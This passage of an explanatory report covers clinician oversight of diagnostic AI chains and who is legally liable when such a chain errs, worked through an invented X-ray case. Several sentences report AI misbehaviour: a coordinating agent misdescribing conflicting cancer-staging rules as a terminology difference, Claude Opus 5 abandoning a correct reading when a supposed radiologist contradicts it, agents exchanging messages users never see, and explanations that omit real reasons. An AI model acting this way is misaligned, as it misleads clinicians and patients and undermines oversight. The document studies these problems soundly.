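Evidence from ordinary care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. They conclude that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. That seems fair, but the comparison can't show whether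 the doctors would have rejected a wrong suggestion. The doctors may also have made little use of the chatbot's assessments.

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns of algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from an algorithm. Trials with doctors therefore need to include both correct and wrong advice, as tests of agents do.

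### A system that waits for a doctor's approval

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed a version called g-AMIE that withholds individual medical advice until a physician approves it. It has several agents and processes a case in this order:

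1. A dialogue agent asks about symptoms and medical history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow it down.
2. A guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient receives it and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice.
3. A third agent writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps.
4. A physician reviews both, edits them if necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

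The physician works on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten doctors. It shows the full conversation on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right, so the physician can compare statements in the note with the patient's own words.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. For comparison, a group of less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had written them. Independent physicians then judged the notes before and after editing.

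Converted from percentages into cases, the results for g-AMIE were:

| Result | Cases out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 56 |
| Reviewer found no clinically significant reason to edit the message | 33 |
| Edits improved the diagnoses | 4 |
| Edits left the quality of the diagnoses unchanged | 43 |
| Edits made the diagnoses worse | 13 |
| Independent physicians thought the message needed different editing | 26 |

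The reviewers shortened long notes, deleted explanations of the diagnoses, and added tests or advice to seek more urgent care. They also removed invented or misreported details, which occurred in 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes. Vedadi and colleagues write that the reviewers corrected these consistently, but they base this on a qualitative assessment, not a count of every error. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, an error a reviewer could detect by comparing the note with the conversation.

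Review helped with factual errors but didn't reliably improve the diagnoses. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, which left less room for improvement than in the human groups' notes, which generally got better after editing. The reviewers also had no special training for the task and couldn't question the patient themselves. Some edits may have been better than they seemed, because reviewers and independent physicians may have had different settings or purposes in mind. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a physician's approval makes an AI diagnosis more accurate.

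Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. The saving is approximate because the consultation times come from an earlier study. g-AMIE's notes were longer than those written by people and took slightly longer to review. In interviews, the physicians described reviewing and editing as hard work.

Closer supervision takes even more time. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), real patients used AMIE before an urgent care visit while a physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could intervene for safety. The patient's own doctor received the conversation and a summary before the visit. Live supervision is sensible for an early study, but it needs a second doctor for the whole conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement at the telehealth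 company Alan, where a general practitioner has to rate every chatbot reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over.

AMIE and the chatbot at Alan handle conversations, so these results can't show how long it takes to check a chain that reads X-rays. The cockpit's layout could still be useful for checking such a chain, with the X-rays in place of the conversation.

### Do visible steps make checking easier?

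Developers often argue that a chain is easier to check than a single model because it leaves intermediate results to inspect. Salehi, Singh and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* (2025) that agents communicate in ordinary language, which may make their reasoning more transparent. In the invented case, a doctor can trace "24 cm²" to an outline on a dated X-ray. If the hospital used an agent team, a record of disagreement could also show the doctor that one agent had flagged possible pneumonia, even if the others outvoted it.

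Salehi and colleagues also acknowledge that a team's complexity may make it harder to understand than a single agent. One problem is the time it takes to read the log. If each of the eight hand-offs in the invented case came with a 190-word explanation, a doctor reading 240 words a minute would need more than six minutes, three times as long as the earlier estimate for a careful check of the draft. Ahn adds that agents may exchange messages the user never sees.

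A summary gives the doctor less to read but can leave out information they need. In MedAgentAudit, a coordinating agent described incompatible rules for staging a cancer as a difference in terminology. A doctor who received only that summary would have no reason to investigate. An explanation can also hide that a model changed its answer, as when Claude Opus 5 described a normal diaphragm as abnormal after a supposed radiologist contradicted it. The doctor would need to see both answers and the statement between them.

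*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct test of explanations. In it, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases with CT or MRI images. They were randomly assigned to work without an LLM or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of the reasoning.

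| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct when the diagnosis was wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would explain. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that such explanations help physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

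The researchers' own figures only partly support this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. Part of the gain may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But they found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, although this excluded cases where the advice may have made the most difference.

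The poor result for the lists of five diagnoses is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The lists averaged about 209 words and the step-by-step explanations about 189, so length doesn't explain the result. The radiologists may have treated the first diagnosis as the answer and the others as evidence that GPT-4 had considered everything.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias. This suggests that systems should display the steps doctors can check. A doctor can compare an outline on an X-ray with the shadow underneath, but a statement that an agent carefully examined the diaphragm gives the doctor much less to check.

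### Displays that researchers have tested

A warning beside the advice may be more useful than a longer explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

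The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising for warnings that take only a second or two to read. The same physicians saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial can't separate their effects. The researchers also planted the errors, and other LLMs may detect a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light could turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and make the doctor more confident in it.

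The tests so far support different displays for different purposes:

| Display | What the test found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step explanation | More correct diagnoses than with no LLM | Whether it helps doctors reject wrong advice |
| List of five diagnoses | No clear benefit, and frequent acceptance of a wrong first diagnosis | Whether another order or layout would work better |
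| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Higher scores when half of the advice was wrong | Whether it works with images and with errors that several models share |
| Conversation, note and message on one screen | Less physician time than a full consultation | Whether another layout would lead to better edits |

Other designs are still proposals. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the mammography study. The traffic light tests a similar idea, but with written cases and a rating from other models. Salehi and colleagues describe proposals to log each agent's contribution, confidence and reasons, mainly for investigating errors afterwards. No published trial appears to have tested whether showing disagreements between agents, or linking each measurement to its outline, helps clinicians catch wrong reports.

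For the invented case, a reasonable first version to test would show the two dated X-rays with removable outlines, the draft beside them and one line for any unresolved disagreement. To avoid being influenced by the draft, the doctor would look at the new X-ray and record a first impression before seeing it. If this took 30 seconds per patient, a department with 200 chest X-rays a day would need another 100 minutes of doctors' time daily.

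## Who is responsible under the law

The doctor who signs the draft takes on some legal responsibility for it, but the companies behind the chain and the hospital that installed it have duties too. How responsibility is divided among them depends on what went wrong.

Suppose every file in the hospital's image archive has two dates, one for when the radiographer took the X-ray and one for when the archive last copied the file. An hour after the woman's new X-ray, the hospital moves its older images to a new archive. The orchestrator picks the file with the latest copying date, which is now the X-ray from fourteen months ago. The classifier and the segmentation model process it correctly. The draft reports a small, unchanged effusion of 9 cm², although the new X-ray shows 24 cm². The doctor signs the draft without opening the X-ray and sends the woman home, and two days later she returns by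 ambulance.

### Five parties and a fault between them

| Party | Role in the invented case | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the general LLM | Supplies the model behind the orchestrator and report writer | Training, updates and terms of use |
| Makers of the specialised models | Supply the classifier and segmentation model | Accuracy and the stated use |
| Integrator | Connects the parts and sells the chain | Prompts, tool descriptions, file details and checks |
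| Hospital | Buys and runs the chain | The archive, staff training and time for review |
| Clinician | Signs the report and treats the patient | Whether to open the X-ray and what to do next |

One company can have several of these roles, and a hospital that builds its own chain is also the integrator.

Each maker can argue that its own part worked, because the fault is a mismatch between the parts. The archive supplied both dates, as its manual describes. The LLM had no instruction on which date to use and chose a plausible one. The classifier scored the file it received. Tracing the fault is harder when the integrator can't inspect the LLM. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that US regulators see limited transparency in third-party models as an obstacle to tracing errors.

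The number of organisations running the chain also matters. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs entirely, systems in which several organisations follow agreed rules, and open networks with no central authority. If the hospital runs every model on its own computers, it can change any of them. If the LLM runs on another company's servers, the hospital can correct its archive but has to rely on a contract for the rest.

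An orchestrator can also use a tool for a purpose that nobody approved. Some X-ray software is authorised only to move urgent images up the reading queue. A false alarm then takes up a little of a radiologist's time, and somebody still reads every image. If an orchestrator calls the same software and the report writer turns its flag into "pleural effusion", the flag becomes a diagnosis. The software's maker may never have tested it for diagnosis, and the tool call looks the same whether the flag is used to sort the queue or to diagnose.

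### When software counts as a device in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January. It isn't binding, but it explains how FDA interprets four conditions that Congress wrote into law in 2016. Decision-support software escapes the definition of a device only if it meets all four:

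1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or certain signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results, reports or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software.

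Applied to the invented chain, the conditions give different results for different parts:

| Part | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and segmentation model | Device | They analyse a medical image |
| Program that measures the mask | Device | FDA counts measuring an image as analysis |
| Record-retrieval agent | Probably not a device | It summarises records for a professional |
| Report writer | Depends on its use | It handles only text, but the text may guide an urgent decision |
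| Whole chain, sold as one product | Contains device functions | It produces findings from an image |

One of FDA's examples is close to this case. Software that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis for the radiologist to revise may give only one recommendation, which strictly fails the third condition. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against it if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But if the software also analyses the image to produce the findings, as the invented chain does, it's a device that FDA will oversee.

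Software that handles only text can still count as a device. In a town hall in March, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials described software that uses a radiologist's written findings to decide whether to transfer a stroke patient. They classed it as a device because it gives a specific instruction and the decision is urgent. FDA considers whether the clinician has time to review the reasons for a recommendation, not just whether the setting is an emergency. Similarly, the officials said an LLM can meet the fourth condition if a professional can properly review the basis for its recommendations.

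Under the guidance, the output of image software generally counts as "medical information" only if the hospital uses that software in line with its FDA-required labelling. Report-writing software that turns a queue flag into a diagnosis may therefore fail the second condition, even if it receives only a word and a number. Doctors in the US may generally use a device for a purpose outside its labelling, but a company that sells a chain for such a purpose has given the product a new intended use.

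### Products with several functions

Many products combine device functions with functions that FDA doesn't regulate as devices. US law still allows FDA to assess how the other functions affect the device function. If the integrator sells the record-retrieval agent and the classifier together, FDA could therefore ask what happens when the agent supplies the wrong X-ray.

This works less well when different companies sell the parts. The classifier may have FDA authorisation, while another company sells the orchestrator as general workflow software. FDA accepts that some agent systems may not be devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The review of the classifier wouldn't normally cover how another company's orchestrator selects files, so the part that caused an error could be one that no regulator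 had examined.

### Changes after authorisation

A manufacturer can ask FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes each intended change, its possible effects and how the manufacturer will test it. If FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. According to Covington, FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them.

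Such a plan could suit a classifier whose manufacturer wants to retrain it every year. It's a poor fit for an LLM that another company may update without notice, because the manufacturer can't test a change it doesn't know about. The integrator can reduce this risk with a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of updates.

FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI, released in August 2026 and open for comment until 19 October. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes to third-party models. FDA also suggested a voluntary file in which an LLM maker could give the agency confidential information about its model. Device makers could then refer to this file. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the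 file wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

The paper favours testing the finished product. FDA describes an approach modelled on how doctors qualify, with a test of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes a passage stating that FDA would evaluate the final device as users will receive it, not the underlying model or another part in isolation. For the invented chain, that should mean testing how the X-ray is selected as well as testing the classifier.

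The FDA would also consider how much a function does by itself and how much harm a wrong output could cause. A chain that drafts a report for a doctor would act less independently than one that orders treatment, but an error by either could cause serious harm.

None of this is policy yet. FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper isn't draft guidance and doesn't address whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Some lawyers doubt that FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Covington warns that formal guidance could be months or years away.

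At least one company says FDA has cleared its agent software. UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance in June and calls the product the first medical-device software with LLMs that deal directly with patients. By the company's account, its agents can adjust a diabetic patient's insulin within limits a physician sets. The product doesn't read images, and no FDA authorisation for an LLM that directs several imaging models had come to light by late 2026.

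### Device law in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It moves to class IIb if the resulting decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer before the device can be sold. The invented chain would probably be in class IIb or III, because a missed effusion can seriously harm a breathless patient.

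The EU regulation deals more directly than US guidance with products made from other products. A company may combine devices that carry the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, if it checks and declares that they are compatible. If one part lacks the mark, or the combination doesn't fit the parts' original purposes, the law treats the whole as a new device that needs its own assessment. An orchestrator that uses queue software for diagnosis could trigger this rule. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device on the market also takes on the manufacturer's duties.

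A hospital that builds its own chain can use an exemption for devices made and used in-house. It must work under a suitable quality system, show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and keep the device within its own legal entity, which means it can't sell the chain to a neighbouring hospital.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include medical devices that contain AI and need assessment by a notified body. Providers have to manage risks, test the system, document it and make sure it records events automatically. The provider is usually the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. In the invented chain, that would normally be the integrator.

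Under Article 25, a hospital or another company becomes the provider if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that turns a general LLM into a diagnostic orchestrator could therefore become a provider. The original supplier must then provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

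The same article requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its AI components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. In the invented case, the integrator could use the agreement to require notice of updates. The requirement for an agreement might not cover the archive, because an ordinary database isn't necessarily an AI component.

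Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. A system that gives clinicians a draft report with a signature button but no link to the X-ray would be hard to defend under this article, especially since clinicians often miss wrong advice.

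Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. The hospital has to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with enough training, authority and support, and monitor how the system performs. If it controls the input data, it also has to make sure the data are relevant to the system's purpose, so it is responsible for problems such as old X-rays with misleading dates. If it sees a serious risk, it has to stop using the system and inform the provider.

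These duties don't apply yet. The amendment of July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The earlier date could still apply to a chain that ranks emergency patients by urgency, because the Act's separate list includes systems for triaging them. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly.

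The rules could change again before then. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of device law that would also remove most of the AI Act's direct requirements for medical devices, leaving them regulated mainly under device law.

### Product liability

Product liability law determines whether an injured person can claim compensation from a product's maker, and it is separate from the rules a company must meet to sell a device. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, which was uncertain under the 1985 directive. It doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

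The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the product can be expected to interact with other products, so the integrator couldn't easily argue that the archive's dates were someone else's responsibility.

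The patient can claim against the maker of the finished product and the maker of any component whose defect made the product defective. A component maker can avoid liability if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains the component. In the invented case, the classifier's maker has a strong defence because the classifier correctly scored the image it received. The maker of the LLM could argue that the integrator should have specified the right date. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek a share from the others.

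The directive also makes complex faults easier to prove. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a case is so technical that proof is still excessively difficult, the patient may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can challenge each presumption.

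A hospital that develops a chain for its own use can count as a manufacturer, and so can anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back into use. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when sold if a later update under its control introduced the defect.

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed, but the ruling came early in the case and did not involve medical devices.

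FDA's permission to sell a device protects its maker from state-law claims only in some cases. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked many such claims about devices that had passed FDA's most demanding review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it allowed claims about a device that FDA had cleared because of its similarity to an existing one. FDA clears most imaging AI this way, so the makers can't normally rely on *Riegel*.

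### The clinician, the hospital and the contract

In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that a clinician owed her a duty, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and thereby harmed her. The emergency doctor can't meet that standard just by showing that the AI was wrong. The court would ask whether a careful doctor would have opened a breathless patient's X-ray before sending her home. That depends on circumstances such as whether a radiologist was available and whether the draft contained any sign of a problem.

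The standard can also change if hospitals come to rely on such chains routinely, and a doctor who ignores a correct warning may then be easier to sue. A doctor could therefore face a claim for accepting a wrong draft or rejecting a correct one. Either way, the best protection is a note of what the doctor checked and why.

A hospital is usually responsible for its employees' negligence. It can also be negligent itself, as the Illinois Supreme Court established in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). In the invented case, the patient could argue that the hospital should have retested the chain after moving the archive, and that it gave its doctors too little time to check the drafts. These claims don't depend on whether the doctor was careless.

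As of late 2026, there was no known published court decision on harm from a medical system that chains language and vision models. The closest guidance is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a hospital that made the same argument about its AI system would probably fail too.

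Contracts then determine who bears the final cost. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and vendors often cap it. Suppose the hospital pays the patient $900,000 and the integrator's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, or $150,000. The hospital must cover the remaining $750,000, even if a court would have blamed the integrator for most of the error. The contract between the integrator and the LLM maker may also cap liability or exclude medical use. Under the EU directive, companies can't use a contract to limit the patient's claim against them, but they can generally agree how to share the cost among themselves.

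### Who could answer for the wrong X-ray

| Rules | Most exposed party | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Integrator | Did the chain need FDA's permission, and did testing cover the choice of X-ray? |
| US product liability | Integrator, possibly the LLM maker | Would a reasonable design have checked when the radiographer took the X-ray? |
| US malpractice | Doctor and hospital | Would a careful doctor have opened the X-ray, and should the hospital have retested the chain? |
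| EU device law and AI Act | Integrator as provider, hospital as deployer | Did the design, instructions, input data and oversight meet the rules? |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Integrator | Did the chain lack the safety that people are entitled to expect? |
| National negligence law in the EU | Doctor and hospital | Did either fall below the required standard of care? |

The integrator looks most exposed to liability. It chose how the orchestrator identifies the latest X-ray, and it could have added a simple rule to compare the date the radiographer took the image with the date of the visit. Opening the X-ray would probably have revealed the error, which weakens the doctor's position. The classifier's maker is the least exposed, unless it had promised that its software would reject old images.

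A breach of device law or the AI Act can lead to a fine or a ban on sales, but it doesn't by itself entitle the patient to compensation. It can still help her claim, particularly through the EU directive's presumption of a defect.

### Logs as evidence

These arguments depend on records. Ahn warns that systems with several agents can spread responsibility, so they should preserve each agent's role, the patient's identity, the source of every input, the actions taken and the route for passing a problem to a person. For the wrong X-ray, the parties would need at least:

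| Question | Record |
|---|---|
| Which X-ray did the classifier process? | Examination number, both dates and a code computed from the file's contents |
| Why did the orchestrator choose it? | The prompt, the list of available files and the exact tool call |
| Which versions were running? | Version numbers for every model, prompt and tool, with update notices |
| Did a check raise a warning? | The result of each check and what staff did about it |
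| What did the doctor see and do? | The draft as displayed, the edits and whether the doctor opened the X-ray |
| Who had agreed to prevent the error? | Contracts, instructions and the results of acceptance tests |
| Would the right X-ray have changed the treatment? | Both X-rays, the clinical notes and an independent expert's opinion |

The exact inputs and outputs are better evidence than an agent's explanation of its answer, which often omits the real reason. The hospital also can't count on rerunning the case, because the LLM maker may have retired that version of the model.

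The AI Act requires providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other laws set different rules. Patients have longer than six months to bring a claim. Under the Product Liability Directive, a patient generally has three years from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and the responsible company. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may lose the evidence that it acted properly, or that the integrator didn't. Keeping them longer means storing more sensitive patient data, so the hospital needs to justify the period and strictly control access.

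Logs meant to protect a doctor can also be used against that doctor. The patient's lawyer will use a log showing that the doctor signed the draft after 20 seconds without opening the X-ray. But if the logs show that every doctor in the department had to sign a draft every 20 seconds, they are evidence against the hospital instead.

### Competing proposals

Ahn argues that accountability should stay with clinicians. This gives the patient an identifiable person to hold responsible and fits existing malpractice law. But a doctor can't inspect an LLM's training or the integrator's file rules, and making the doctor answer for them would give the LLM's developer and the integrator little reason to improve.

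The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, wants developers to accept liability when autonomous AI systems fail or misdiagnose, arguing that developers are best placed to manage the risk. This would benefit doctors, but the argument is sound where nobody has a realistic chance to intervene. It fits the invented chain less well, because a doctor reviews each report.

In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, because medical AI performs differently from place to place. Liability would shift to the developer if it withheld information that a hospital needs to monitor the product. In a chained system, this would give every supplier a strong reason to share logs and announce updates.

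David Vladeck suggested in 2014, writing about driverless cars, that courts could treat the companies behind a machine as a common enterprise and make them share the cost, without having to find the faulty part. This would suit a fault that arises from how two parts work together, but it could also make the careful maker of a classifier pay for an integrator's mistake. Søren Holm and colleagues have argued for no-fault compensation, which would pay patients without requiring them to show who was to blame. Patients would probably be paid sooner, but somebody would still need to investigate the error and have a reason to fix it.

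When a chain is sold as one product, it seems most practical to hold the integrator responsible first and let it recover money from any supplier whose part was defective. The integrator chooses the parts and can test them together before the sale. FDA's emphasis on the finished device and the EU's rules for manufacturers both tend to support this approach. The case for it is weaker when a hospital connects separately bought tools itself, because the hospital is then doing the integrator's job, possibly without the staff for it.
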